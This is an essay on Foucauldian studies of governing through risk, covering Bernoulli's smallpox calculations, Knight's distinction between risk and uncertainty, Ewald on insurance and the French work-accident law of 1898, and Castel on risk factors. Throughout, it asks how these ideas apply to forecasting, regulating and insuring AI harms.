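# Governing through risk: Foucauldian studies of insurance, calculation and audit, and their application to AI

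## What Foucault and his successors meant by governing through risk

Governmentality studies examines the practical means by which authorities try to shape how people behave. The field spans sociology, law, political theory and accounting, and grew out of lectures that the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) gave at the Collège de France in Paris in 1978. Researchers in one strand of the field treat risk as a way of handling events. Somebody counts accidents, illnesses or thefts across a large group, works out how often they happen and to whom, and uses the result to decide what to do. A fire is a danger even if nobody counts fires, but in this vocabulary it becomes a risk once somebody can give it a rate and compare it with other fires.

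### Government and governmentality

Foucault revived an older meaning of "government", wider than the everyday sense of the state or the cabinet. Rose, O'Malley and Valverde (2006), in *Gubernamentalidad*, the Spanish version of their review of the field, quote his summary of a course from 1979–80, where government covers any technique for directing human behaviour, including the government of children, of souls, of a household, of a state or of oneself. Government in this sense is milder than domination. Hindess explains in *Power, Government, Politics* that it works through the way people regulate their own behaviour and leaves them some liberty in doing so, and that churches, employers, banks and professional bodies do a good deal of it. A fire insurer governs a warehouse owner in this sense when it charges less for a building with sprinklers, although it cannot order the owner to install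 them.

Foucault introduced the word "governmentality" partway through his 1978 course. He began the course on 11 January by announcing a study of "bio-power", his name for the ways in which politics took hold of human beings as a biological species. *The Beginning of a Study of Biopower* (Erlenbusch-Anderson, 2020) recounts that on 1 February he told his audience he would really like to undertake a history of governmentality. His definition was broad, covering the institutions, procedures, calculations and tactics through which this kind of power operates. Later writers mostly use the term for the ways of thinking and the techniques through which authorities govern, and for the study of both.

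Such authorities govern a population, by which Foucault meant more than the inhabitants of a territory. In his account, as Rose and colleagues summarize it, European administrators in the eighteenth century came to see that a population had regular rates of birth, sickness and death. Decrees had not produced these rates and could not simply abolish them, so anyone who wanted to change them had to learn about them first.

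### Smallpox in the 1978 lectures

*Security, Territory, Population*, the published text of Foucault's course, begins with theft. A law can forbid stealing and hang the thief. A disciplinary system keeps the law and adds surveillance and inspections before the crime, and correction through prison and obligatory work after it. Another approach, which Foucault called "security", starts from different questions: how many thefts to expect in a given town or in a year of famine, what they cost, and what it costs to repress them. The aim is to hold theft around an average that society can bear, with no expectation of eliminating it.

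He found the same patterns in the history of disease. Medieval authorities excluded lepers and so divided people into two classes. Plague regulations divided the town into a grid and told each household when its members could go out, what they should eat and when they had to show themselves to an inspector. With smallpox in the eighteenth century, the problem was to work out how many people caught it, at what ages, how many of them died, and whether inoculation would reduce deaths.

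Inoculation meant putting matter from a smallpox pustule into the skin of a healthy person, usually a child. The illness that followed was generally mild and gave lifelong immunity, but it killed some of the children. In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli told the Paris Academy of Sciences whether the bargain was a good one, and Gosztonyi (2021), in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, reconstructs his method. He took a mortality table for the city of Breslau, which showed how many of 1,000 one-year-olds would still be alive at each later age. No records gave the ages at which smallpox killed, so he made two assumptions. Anyone who had not yet had the disease stood a 1 in *n* chance of catching it each year, and 1 in *m* of those who caught it died. If ξ people are alive at age *x*, the number *s* who have never had smallpox is then

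*s* = *m*ξ / ((*m* − 1)e^(*x*/*n*) + 1)

Bernoulli set both *m* and *n* at 8. With those values, about 31 per cent of living ten-year-olds and about 9 per cent of twenty-year-olds have not yet had smallpox. He could then work out the smallpox deaths at each age and draw up a second table for an imaginary population without the disease. Life expectancy at birth was 26 years and 7 months in the real population and 29 years and 8 months in the imaginary one. He supposed that inoculation killed fewer than 1 in 100 people. Even if it killed 1 in 100, the gain in life expectancy would still be about two years and nine months.

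In Foucault's view, such calculations changed what a disease was. Earlier physicians spoke of a "prevailing disease" that belonged to a place, a climate or a way of life. This idea gave way to that of cases distributed over a population, from which risks could be calculated. A newborn had about a 2 in 3 chance of catching smallpox, and the chance of dying from it varied with age, town and occupation. Comparing risks shows what is dangerous, such as being under three years old or living in a town. Foucault also used the term "crisis" for the moments when contagion makes cases multiply suddenly. Policy can then aim to reduce the differences between groups, for instance by bringing the death rate of small children closer to the general one. An official who works from smallpox tables needs to know the rates and succeeds if they fall, whereas a plague inspector had to know what each household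 was doing.

In the lectures, Foucault gives the smallpox death rate as 1 in 7.782 "for the whole population". This figure needs care because it is very near the 1 in 8 that Bernoulli used for people who had already caught the disease. Bernoulli's model gave about 1 in 13 for the population as a whole.

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked Bernoulli's paper at the Academy later in 1760. He objected that the risk must vary with age, that nobody had the data, and that an average hid the choice a person actually faced. He reasoned that the extra years come at the end of life, whereas inoculation may kill within weeks, and that statistics are no comfort to a father who has had his son inoculated and lost him. Gosztonyi notes that d'Alembert seems to have missed that the three years were an average over many lives, and he ended up in favour of inoculation anyway. But he had identified a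 real difference between what is good for a population and what is reasonable for one of its members, which Bernoulli had more or less conceded. An editor's note to Foucault's lectures quotes Bernoulli as saying that it is always in the interest of princes to favour inoculation, provided one leaves the individual's point of view aside.

The example works better as an illustration than as history. Foucault says that probability helped to make inoculation acceptable to doctors and administrators, but he asserts this more than he documents it. Many people in France distrusted inoculation, and the argument over its dangers became irrelevant only after Edward Jenner published his much safer cowpox vaccine in 1798. The episode shows that people had learned to pose a question of policy in terms of rates, but it is weaker evidence that rates decided the policy.

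Foucault also warned his audience against treating law, discipline and security as three successive ages, because security still uses the older methods. Keeping crime near an acceptable average requires a great deal of new legislation, as well as surveillance and diagnosis of individual offenders. So a government that uses prohibitions and inspectors may also be governing by calculation, and a statute full of the word "risk" may still operate mainly by forbidding things.

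### Why these authors study techniques

Bernoulli's table is an example of what this literature calls a technology of government, a practical device for shaping conduct. Audits and insurance policies are also examples, and Foucault's colleague François Ewald took the insurance policy as the model for all the others.

The interest in devices came partly from dissatisfaction with Marxism. In *Governing the Present*, Miller and Rose (2008) describe how radical academics in 1970s Britain explained schools, courts and clinics by the economic function they served or the class whose interests they protected. Miller and Rose thought these accounts assumed the answer, because they used the state and the ruling class to explain everything else without explaining either. They therefore moved, in their phrase, "from why to how", and studied accountants, psychologists, social workers and factory managers,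 because, they argued, a state can govern only through the work of people like these.

A second reason is that, as O'Malley points out in *Governmentality and the analysis of risk*, statistical probabilities have very little political content until somebody applies them to a problem. Doctors use genetic risk factors to manage pregnancies, police forces use risk profiles to look for terrorists, and traffic authorities treat speed as a risk factor for crashes. These authorities want quite different things from patients, suspects and drivers. If O'Malley is right, knowing that an institution "uses risk" tells us almost nothing, and researchers have to study the details of each scheme.

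The approach has limits, which its practitioners mostly admit. O'Malley (2008) writes in *Governmentality and Risk* that it concentrates on plans and programmes, and pays little attention to why risk techniques spread or how widely people accept them. Hindess adds that it gives little account of parties, pressure groups and social movements, whose struggles over who controls the state are a large part of what most people mean by politics. Studying plans also doesn't show whether they work. In a 1980 afterword that Rose and colleagues discuss, Foucault's translator Colin Gordon argued that the world contains many programmes, often at odds with each other, but is not a programmed world. A regulator's handbook is good evidence of how the regulator thinks, but showing that it changes anyone's behaviour requires other evidence.

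### Knight on risk and uncertainty

Much of the later argument depends on a distinction from economics between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Knight (1921) drew it in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to explain why businesses make profits at all, and concluded that profit comes from uncertainty.

Knight distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty" by whether one can form a group of like instances. His example of risk is champagne. Some bottles burst in the cellar, and no producer can say which ones will. But in a large cellar the proportion hardly changes from year to year, so the producer treats the breakage as a fixed cost, like labour, and passes it on to the customer. Fire differs only in that most owners have too few buildings for their losses to even out, so an insurer groups many owners together to get the same constancy. His example of uncertainty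 is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer can make some calculations, but the decision is so nearly unique that no table of similar cases would tell him the odds of being wrong.

Knight was more careful about this distinction than summaries of him suggest. He thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was one of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and hardly any decision is wholly without precedent. He also insisted that people do put odds on unique events. A manufacturer forms an estimate and then estimates how far to trust it, and the resulting fraction looks like a probability taken from fire statistics. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat the two fractions as the same kind of thing. He allowed a partial exception when an observer can group one person's past judgments and see how often that person was right, which gives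 the estimate some statistical basis, though within narrow limits.

Foucauldian writers changed Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Knight thought that whether something is a risk or an uncertainty depends mainly on the situation, while they think it depends on how somebody chooses to deal with the situation. For the same voyage, a shipowner can trust the captain's judgment or buy a policy that an underwriter has priced from records of past losses. O'Malley accepts that government that relies heavily on statistics differs from government that does not, but he thinks the differences among risk schemes may matter more than the line between risk and uncertainty.

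### The authors, and three questions about AI

Ewald worked with Foucault at the Collège de France and published his main book, on insurance and the French welfare state, in 1986. Robert Castel, a French sociologist who had written mainly about psychiatry, published a book on the management of risks in 1981. Most English-speaking readers discovered both men's work through *The Foucault Effect* (1991), a collection edited by Graham Burchell, Colin Gordon and Peter Miller, which contains Ewald's "Insurance and Risk" and Castel's "From Dangerousness to Risk". Pat O'Malley, a criminologist and sociologist of law who taught for years in Australia, has written about risk since the early 1990s. The sociologist Mitchell Dean published *Governmentality*, a widely used account of the approach, in 1999.

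Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, shares the group's interest in mundane techniques, but his work is not part of theirs. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) is about the spread of checking and inspection. The group's main opponent was the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose *Risk Society* appeared in German in 1986. Beck held that the worst modern hazards cannot be calculated at all.

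None of the books named here is about artificial intelligence, and people who worry about AI talk about risk constantly but may not mean what these authors meant. AI researchers and professional forecasters estimate the percentage chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or cause a comparable disaster. These numbers are not based on a record of past cases, so they look like the manufacturer's estimate. Can they still function as risks and change what governments and companies do? The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers according to the risk they pose, with stricter rules for the higher tiers. Did anyone measure rates of harm to set the tiers, or did legislators decide which uses they objected to and call the result risk? The question is most practical for insurers, who need many similar losses that do not all arrive together. Can they find such losses in AI, when a single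 failure might hit every policyholder on the same day?

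## Ewald on insurance and the move from fault to risk

François Ewald argued that the French welfare state grew out of a change in how people dealt with accidents. From 1841, a French worker who lost a hand in a machine could get compensation from his employer only by proving that the employer was at fault. In 1898 parliament made employers pay for such injuries regardless of who was at fault, on the view that accidents are a normal cost of running an industry. Ewald tells this story in *L'État providence* (1986), published in English as *The Birth of Solidarity*, and sets out the concepts behind it in the essay "Insurance and Risk". He later became a professor of insurance in Paris, according to Columbia Law School's *François Ewald* (2015).

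### Four meanings of insurance

Ewald wanted to know what the many arrangements called "insurance" have in common. *Reading ‘Insurance and Risk’* (Nagashima, 2017), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on his essay, explains that he distinguishes four things. The first is an abstract technique that combines statistics with payments. The second is the institutions that use this technique, such as mutual societies, private companies and state funds. The third is the forms of insurance these institutions offer, such as life policies or accident cover. The fourth is the insurance imagination, meaning the ideas people in a given society have about what they could usefully insure.

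The technique of insurance does not determine how people will use it. Actuaries can price a life policy with much the same mathematics as a fire policy, but somebody first has to think of a death as a financial loss. Ewald quotes an earlier writer's account of how this happened. Merchants insured ships, and then people insured houses and harvests. Later they came to see themselves as a kind of capital that death could destroy too early, and invented life insurance. Accident, sickness and pension insurance followed once they saw that this capital could also stand idle. In *The Values of Insurance*, Ewald (2019) calls insurance the "offspring of capital" and explains why it began at sea. Feudal wealth was tied to the land and did not need insurance, but wealth that circulated could be lost in transit.

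### "Nothing is a risk in itself"

Ewald uses "risk" for a way of treating events that can happen to a group of people, or more exactly to things of value that the group owns. "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality," he writes, in a passage that Mitchell Dean quotes at the head of his chapter *Risk, calculable and incalculable*. Ewald adds that anything can be a risk, depending on how one analyses the danger.

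Ewald accepts that dangers are real, but says that the insurer "produces risks" by offering cover for events that people had put down to bad luck. Nagashima gives the example of two people with the same cancer, one who leaves the illness to fate and one who takes out a policy against its costs. Only the second treats it as a risk. Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, take this further. An insurer can divide up what it may have to pay and pass a portion to a company in Munich or Zurich. Ewald asks what this portion still has in common with the event that each policyholder fears.

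The essay also contains a narrower version of the claim, which readers quote less often. Ewald writes that everything can be a risk in so far as the techniques of insurance can handle that type of event. Under the broader version alone, anyone could turn any danger into a risk by looking at it in the right way. The narrower version sets a condition that some dangers may fail however one looks at them. It is the better guide to his position, because he goes on to list three marks that an event must have before an insurer can treat it as a risk.

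### Calculable, collective and a capital sum

For Ewald, a risk must be calculable, which distinguishes it from a mere bet. Calculating it requires a statistical table showing that events of a certain kind recur regularly, and then applying the calculus of probabilities to that table. Ewald traces the discovery of this regularity in accidents to mid-nineteenth-century mining statistics. Among a large number of workers in the same occupation, the level of accidents stayed constant from year to year.

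Ewald compares a judge with an insurer in a passage that Nagashima (2018) discusses. The judge works back from the damage to a fault, supposing that the accident would not have happened if a certain person had behaved properly. The insurer starts from the number of accidents in a year and takes no interest in what anyone might have done differently. Ewald concludes that fault is only one way of looking at accidents, and perhaps not the most effective one. He does not conclude that accidents are unavoidable.

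A risk must also be collective. An accident happens to particular people, but the risk of an accident belongs to a whole population. Ewald says that, strictly speaking, individual risks do not exist. French judges traditionally measured conduct against that of a "good father of the family", and Ewald points out that even this careful man puts others in some danger. So everybody in the population is both a source of risk and exposed to it. People still differ in their probability of loss, but an insurer can only express the difference by comparing them with other members of the group.

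This part of Ewald's argument is somewhat harder to defend now that insurers with detailed data on each customer can try to charge everyone for "their" risk. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) contrasts this with the collective terms in which actuaries have historically calculated premiums, but it also reports that actuaries have not fundamentally changed what they do. Ewald's point would still hold with a good deal of personalization, because a premium for a 43-year-old night driver with two past claims still depends on what happened to other people like him.

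Ewald's last characteristic of risk is that it is a capital. He later put this more bluntly in *Risk in Contemporary Society* (2000), where he wrote that insurance risk is "nothing but the assessment of a value". An insurer covers a sum of money that stands for the loss, so it can compensate someone for a lost arm or a dead parent even though nobody can repair the loss itself. A court is supposed to award damages that match the full extent of the injury, whereas an insurer pays on a scale set beforehand in the contract. Ewald admits that any price for an arm is arbitrary but denies that this makes it unjust, since the same rules apply to everyone under the contract.

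Ewald thought workers lost something in this change, as Nagashima (2018) explains in the fourth part of the commentary. A worker who sued his employer was in an unequal fight, but he was fighting for public recognition that the employer had wronged him. Under accident insurance, workers fought to get as much money as possible for a disability. An expert replaced the judge and found the worker's place in a table of injuries.

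### What ten thousand workers do to the question of fault

Suppose each of 10,000 workers has a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a given year, and every accident costs 1,000 francs. The expected loss per worker is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 francs. Actuaries call this the pure premium, because it leaves out the insurer's expenses, profit and reserves.

For one worker alone, 10 francs is a poor guide to the year ahead. He will lose either nothing or 1,000 francs. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5 francs. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss across *n* workers is smaller:

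99.5 / √*n*

With 10,000 workers it comes to about 1 franc. The fund should expect 100 accidents, and in about 95 years out of 100 it will have between 80 and 120. Charging 12 francs instead of 10 would cover the bill in roughly 98 years out of 100. This illustrates the law of large numbers. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot used the same kind of formula to show how members' yearly contributions to a mutual insurance society become steadier as the membership grows. His work is now available as *English Translation of Cournot's "Exposition de la théorie des chances"* (2019).

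Pooling does much less when few people take part. Landes (2013), in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance*, imagines ten merchants who each have a 10 per cent chance of losing a $1,000 cargo. He reasons that if each pays $100 into a common fund, each can count on keeping $900. But that works only if exactly one ship sinks, which has about a 39 per cent chance of happening. There is a 26 per cent chance that two or more will sink, leaving the fund short. Landes himself calls the example simplistic and goes on to invoke the law of large numbers.

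Ewald makes a mistake on the same point. He says that a given mine or factory will show a consistent percentage of injuries whatever the size of its workforce. In a workshop of 100 people with the 1 per cent rate above, about 37 years in 100 would have no accidents, and about 8 would have three or more. Somebody who collected the figures for a whole trade would see a steady rate, but the owner of such a workshop never would, so he could easily believe that accidents come from carelessness.

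The calculation also depends heavily on accidents being independent of one another. Cournot noted that a single fire can destroy many houses insured with the same office. The table below shows the effect of even a slight correlation between workers' accidents. A correlation of 0 means that one worker's accident doesn't change the probability of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always happen together.

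| Number of workers | Pure premium | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent accidents | Same, with a correlation of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.95 | 14.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.95 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, adding workers stops reducing the standard deviation once it is about as large as the premium. In the extreme case, all 10,000 work beside one boiler that has a 1 per cent chance of exploding and injuring everybody. The pure premium is still 10 francs, but the fund collects 100,000 francs a year and will one day owe 10 million. In *Epidemic and Insurance*, Barry (2022) draws a related contrast between insurance, where the group protects its members by pooling their risks, and an epidemic, where the group endangers them.

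Take the 100 workers who have accidents in an ordinary year, and suppose that the accidents are independent after all. Perhaps 20 of the workers were careless, 20 had a negligent employer, and nobody can explain the other 60 accidents. A court has to sort the cases into these groups, because the answer decides who pays. The fund needs 100,000 francs whatever the mixture, and will need about the same next year, so its managers can set aside who was at fault and ask how many accidents to expect, what they will cost and who will contribute.

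The causes of accidents still matter to an insurer, because they affect the premium. If guards on the machines halve the accident rate, the pure premium falls to 5 francs. The insurer can measure the effect of guards by comparing factories that have them with factories that don't, without deciding who was to blame for any particular injury.

### The French law of 9 April 1898

French judges were rather late to consider fault in workplace accidents. In the 1830s some appeal courts refused injured workers any compensation, according to Hordern (1991), in *Le droit des accidents du travail au XIXe siècle*. They held that an employer owed only a wage for work, and that the worker had accepted the dangers along with the wage. But on 21 June 1841 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, allowed workers to sue under article 1382 of the Civil Code, the general rule that whoever causes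 damage by his fault must repair it.

The worker had to prove fault, and often there was none to find. A report to the Chamber of Deputies in 1887 put the share of accidents without fault at 68 per cent, and another in 1898 put it at 55 per cent. Of 662 accidents on record at the prefecture in Nantes between 1880 and 1894, more than three quarters were recorded as "accidental", with nobody named as responsible. Adding the cases in which the worker was even slightly at fault and those in which the family was afraid to go to court, Hordern guesses that about 90 per cent of victims received nothing.

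Judges and lawyers tried to compensate more injured workers under the existing rules. Hordern thinks that judges counted more and more conduct as fault so that they could compensate victims, though he warns that precise studies are lacking. Some jurists proposed instead that the employment contract obliged the employer to return the worker as safe and sound as he had arrived. This would have shifted the burden of proof to the employer, but workers would still have received nothing for accidents caused by pure chance or their own imprudence. In the Teffaine judgment of 1896, the Cour de cassation applied a different article of the Civil Code, 1384, which covers damage done by things in a person's keeping. Irdes, in *La prise en charge des accidents du travail*, describes the result as a heavy regime of civil liability and treats the law of 1898 as partly a response to it.

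Parliament had been arguing about the matter since 1880, when Martin Nadaud, a deputy and former worker, proposed making employers liable unless they could prove that the victim was at fault. From 1888 the debate turned towards "professional risk", the idea that danger comes with an industry and that the industry should pay for it. Large employers used the Senate to delay one bill after another. The Chamber finally passed the law unanimously and without debate on 9 April 1898, when its session was about to end.

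The text printed in the *Bulletin de l'Inspection du travail* in 1898 covers accidents "by the fact of work, or on the occasion of work" in building, factories, transport, mines and anywhere that used explosives or powered machinery. The employer owed compensation if the victim was off work for more than four days. A worker who was totally and permanently disabled received a pension of two thirds of his annual wage. One who was partly disabled for life received half the wages he had lost, and one who was temporarily disabled received half his daily wage from the fifth day. A man earning 1,200 francs a year would get 800 if he could never work again. If his injury cut his earnings to 800, he would get 200. If he died and left a widow and two young children, they would get 540 between them.

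In return, workers lost any other claim against the employer under Article 2, so a worker with a strong case lost the chance of full damages. French governments have continued to describe the system as an exchange. One reply to a deputy, on the website of the Assemblée nationale, describes fixed compensation as what workers accept in return for not having to look for the employer's fault.

Fault remained in the law, but in most cases it no longer decided whether an injured worker received anything. Under article 20, a worker who caused his accident on purpose got nothing. A court could also lower the pension for a worker's "inexcusable fault" or raise it for an employer's. Article 7 let victims sue third parties under the ordinary rules. Farcy (2000), in *Les risques du métier*, therefore goes a little too far in calling the replacement of fault by risk a complete break with the basic ideas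 of civil law.

The effect on criminal trials was much sharper. Prosecutions over work accidents had risen strongly in the 1890s, when employers made up 55 per cent of the accused, up from 2 per cent in the 1880s. After 1898 the courts ruled that a worker could no longer join a criminal case against his employer as a civil party, and Hordern reports that such cases almost disappeared. This fits Ewald's account of what workers lost, though sentences had usually been light before the law as well.

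The law of 1898 fits Ewald's account less well in one respect, because it did not oblige employers to insure. The Chamber had voted for compulsory insurance, but the Senate rejected it. The law created a guarantee fund, which paid pensions for death or permanent disability when an employer or insurer defaulted. (Hordern dates the fund to 1905, but it is already in the text of 1898.) Strictly speaking, parliament passed a liability law and left insurance to others. Even so, the fixed scale let employers calculate what accidents would cost and include the sum in their overheads, and large firms bought policies. By 1907 insurers were collecting 98.4 million francs in premiums for work accidents and paying out 85.7 million in claims and medical costs.

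### From accidents to solidarity

Ewald thought that this law contained the principle of the later welfare state. If accidents are a regular product of industry, it makes little sense to leave the cost with whichever worker happens to be injured. Bruno and Geerkens (2015) quote a legal formulation of this idea, in which professional risk expands until it absorbs every degree of individual fault. Responsibility then falls on "industry", an entity made up of workers and employers. *Loi sur les accidents du travail et l’objectivation du risque* goes further and concludes that under the law of 1898 work itself is the truly responsible party.

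The same reasoning extends easily to sickness, old age and unemployment, which also occur at measurable rates in a large population and have a cost that people can share. In *The Birth of Solidarity*, Ewald (2020) argues that workers and employers, in their conflict over accidents, turned commercial insurance into an instrument of the state. This led to social insurance guaranteed by the state, and to a new conception of law and of what citizens owe each other.

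Members of an insurance fund can have solidarity in this sense without sharing a way of life, liking each other or even knowing each other. Ewald contrasts it with older kinds of mutual help, in which a family, union or commune supported its members but also expected them to keep its rules and accept their place in it. Insurance gives people the help of a group and leaves them otherwise free, and Ewald thought this combination explained its political success. By 1998, when *The Values of Insurance* first appeared in French, he was arguing that a society founded on insurance is highly virtuous. Behrent (2019), in *Introduction to François Ewald's "The Values of Insurance"*, calls that text "triumphalist". "Insurance and Risk" is the more balanced guide because it expresses regret over the worker's lost fight for recognition.

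The step from insurance to solidarity is weaker than Ewald suggests. A fund can charge everyone the same premium, or it can charge a roofer five times as much as a clerk, and the mathematics works either way. With equal premiums the clerks subsidize the roofers, and if they are free to leave they may set up a cheaper fund of their own, which economists call adverse selection. *Better Together?* (2021) contrasts solidarity, which means helping others to bear even the misfortune of being at high risk, with actuarial fairness, which charges people for that risk whether or not they could help it. Landes similarly argues that a strictly actuarial scheme protects people against bad luck but leaves the inequalities between them as they were. To get solidarity out of insurance, a government usually has to make membership compulsory or limit how far premiums may differ, because insurance itself requires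 neither.

### Is the welfare state only insurance?

The economist Christophe Ramaux reread Ewald's book twenty years after it appeared. In *Quelle théorie pour l'État social ?*, Ramaux (2007) accepts that risk and insurance help to explain how the welfare state began, but not that they explain what it is. He argues that it rests on four pillars: social protection, labour law, public services and economic policy to support activity. A theory that starts from accidents reduces all of this to compensation for misfortune. He also objects that Ewald makes the welfare state seem to have developed by itself, when people built it through politics.

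Ewald has a possible reply in "Insurance and Risk", where he says that technologies such as insurance are independent of the policies that use them. On this view, he was describing a technique and a way of reasoning that liberals, socialists and employers could all use for their own ends, and was not trying to explain every aim of the welfare state. Their quarrels over it are therefore no evidence against him. The debates of the 1890s give this some support. The Chamber and the Senate fought over compulsory insurance for years, but by the end both had accepted professional risk.

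This answers Ramaux's complaint about politics only in part. If the technique is independent of policy, it cannot also have produced solidarity, and the choices that turned accident insurance into a welfare state still need a political explanation. The reply is even weaker on the rest of the four pillars. A public school does not compensate anybody for a loss, and a limit on working hours applies to workers who never have an accident. Ewald's account is strongest on social insurance, where it explains how blame lost its central place, but it leaves out too much to serve as a theory of the whole welfare state.

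### The marks a claim about AI would have to meet

Ewald's three marks of risk do not depend on that larger theory, and they give a fairly exact test of whether a harm from AI is a risk in his full sense. First, the harm must belong to a class of similar events with a reasonably stable rate. Second, those events must be spread over a population, so that the members who escape in a given year can pay for those who do not. Third, a sum of money must stand for the loss, and somebody must be able to pay it.

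Regulators who do not sell insurance need only the first two of Ewald's criteria. An official could have used Bernoulli's smallpox table to decide on inoculation even though it put no price on a child's life. A law that claims to sort AI systems by calculated risk should therefore have rates and a population behind its categories, but it does not need a tariff. An insurer of AI also needs a tariff and nearly independent losses. Forecasts of AI catastrophe must first pass the test of calculability. A percentage alone is not enough, because Ewald required that it be calculated from a table of past events. In his later writing on precaution, such as *The return of Descartes's malicious demon* (2002), he turned to dangers that are scientifically uncertain and have no such table.

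## Castel on the move from dangerous people to risk factors, and how AI models are classed

Ewald's accident fund could set its contributions without anyone being suspected or found at fault. Robert Castel studied doctors and officials who used the same sort of statistics to decide whom to suspect. He argued that in the 1970s French administrators were shifting from looking for dangerous people to looking for risk factors, which are characteristics statistically linked to some harm. Castel traced this change through psychiatry and neighbouring professions in *La Gestion des risques* (1981), and returned to it in his 1983 essay "De la dangerosité au risque", known in English as "From Dangerousness to Risk".

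### Why the asylum prevented so little

The French asylum system of the early nineteenth century was based on the view that the mad were dangerous but not responsible for what they did. The state therefore wanted them off the streets but could not punish them. The first psychiatrists proposed compulsory confinement, which they called therapeutic isolation. It would treat the patient and protect everybody else.

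Dangerousness in this sense is a harmful disposition that a doctor attributes to a particular individual, and it is hard to diagnose. Following the 1983 essay, Rodrigues (2017) explains in *Os sentidos do risco no campo da saúde mental* that psychiatrists treated it as a quality the patient already had, although it was also only a possibility. Only a violent act could prove it, and psychiatrists could not tell which patients with no history of violence would later attack someone. They therefore preferred to intervene as a precaution, first by confining patients and later, in some countries, by sterilizing them as well.

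In a preface to the 2011 edition of his book, Castel criticizes the asylum mainly on practical grounds. Doctors had to wait until a patient showed clear symptoms or hurt somebody, by which time it was often too late. Hospitals were also expensive, and the French ones never held many more than 100,000 patients. In the mid-nineteenth century the psychiatrist Bénédict Morel had already proposed watching whole categories of people, especially the working classes, for early signs of trouble. But he had no technique for doing this, and could only ask the local prefect, without success, to help him get inside families' homes.

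### Risk factors and the GAMIN system

Computers supplied the technique that Morel lacked. An administrator can collect records about many people, choose the characteristics that seem to go with a certain harm, and have a program search for people who combine several of them. A match produces an alert, and somebody may then visit the person or family to see whether anything is wrong. Castel thought the order of these steps was new. Earlier surveillance needed the watcher and the watched in the same place, even in the panopticon, the prison design in which one guard could see into every cell. With risk factors, an intervention can start before anyone has seen the person.

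Castel's example was GAMIN, a computer system for screening French infants. A law of July 1970 introduced health certificates for every child at eight days, nine months and twenty-four months. From 1973 the child health services of 34 départements, which covered 60 per cent of young children, processed these certificates by computer. The health ministry asked CNIL, the French data protection authority, for its opinion on the system, and CNIL's *2e rapport annuel 1980 1981* (1981) describes it. The program used about 170 medical and social risk factors and printed a sheet for each child it classed as a priority. The ministry wanted to direct health teams to the families that most needed help and to ensure that children with a known handicap received care. It also wanted statistics and material for medical research.

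Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 infants will develop a serious problem, and that a program issuing such an alert flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 160 children who will have the problem and 980 who won't. A flagged child has about a 14 per cent chance of the problem, seven times the average, so a health service with few staff would have good reason to use the program, even though about six in seven of the flagged children would not develop the problem.

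This is how suspicion extends to whole groups. A mother may get a visit because of her age or occupation, even if no one has noticed anything wrong with her or the child. Castel also thought that power was passing from practitioners to administrators. Planners who knew little about conditions on the ground drew up profiles at their computers, and the work of doctors and social workers became subordinate to these plans. People then had to follow special tracks set by their profile, for instance through separate institutions. An authority could thus marginalise people without locking them up.

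On 16 June 1981 CNIL gave an unfavourable opinion on GAMIN. French law already prohibited decisions about people that rested solely on an automated profile, but CNIL held that GAMIN did not break this rule, since the sheet was only one element in a doctor's decision. It objected to the automatic preselection of children and to the quality of the factors. Some factors recorded facts, while others depended on the opinion of the doctor who filled in the certificate. The program also combined these into further criteria, and the certificates mixed medical details with the parents' social position and work. Practitioners did not agree on the national table of criteria, and départements used their own variants. CNIL nevertheless approved GAMIN for anonymous statistics. In effect it accepted the calculation of rates for a population, as in Bernoulli's work on smallpox, but rejected the use of those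 rates to pick out individual children.

The case supports Castel's account of what the designers of such systems wanted, but it is weaker evidence of a transfer of power. Doctors still decided which children to follow, and processing was so slow that some health teams had to decide before the computer's sheet arrived. The planners also failed to get CNIL's approval in the same year that the book appeared. Castel himself said that he was describing a tendency and that his evidence came only from medicine and psychology.

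In a short preface from 2011, Castel judged that events had confirmed his hypothesis beyond what one could have foreseen, though he offered little proof. He was less hostile to the technique than some of his readers. He accepted that preventive medicine owes a great deal to data that doctors gather long before an illness begins, and he wanted people to ask who combines the factors, how, and for what purpose.

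Psychiatry later moved partly in the direction Castel expected. Rodrigues cites the sociologist Nikolas Rose, who found that psychiatrists had once applied the label "dangerous" to a small number of very ill patients. From the 1990s they began to rate patients in general on a scale, for suicide and self-neglect as well as violence. The task also spread from forensic psychiatrists to everyone who worked in mental health. But these staff mostly rated patients they knew, so assessment still involved a personal encounter even as it reached more people.

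### Did prisons and courts stop looking for dangerous people?

Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon made a similar argument about criminal justice in a 1992 article on the "new penology". They argued that officials in American prisons and parole agencies were losing interest in giving offenders the punishment they deserved or reforming them, and were instead sorting them into groups by risk and trying to manage each group cheaply. This changed what counted as success. Someone who believes in rehabilitation will see it as a failure when a parole agency sends many people back to prison, but a risk manager can take it as a sign that the agency is good at catching people.

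The techniques were much older than the 1970s. Pratt (2001), in *Dangerosité, risque et technologies du pouvoir*, the French version of a 1995 article, traces them to Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of parole. Burgess listed characteristics that seemed to go with success on parole and counted how many each prisoner had. Two years later Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck weighted the characteristics by how well they predicted reoffending. By 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl was arguing that such tables were more accurate than clinical judgment, and that an office clerk could make the prediction once somebody had gathered the data.

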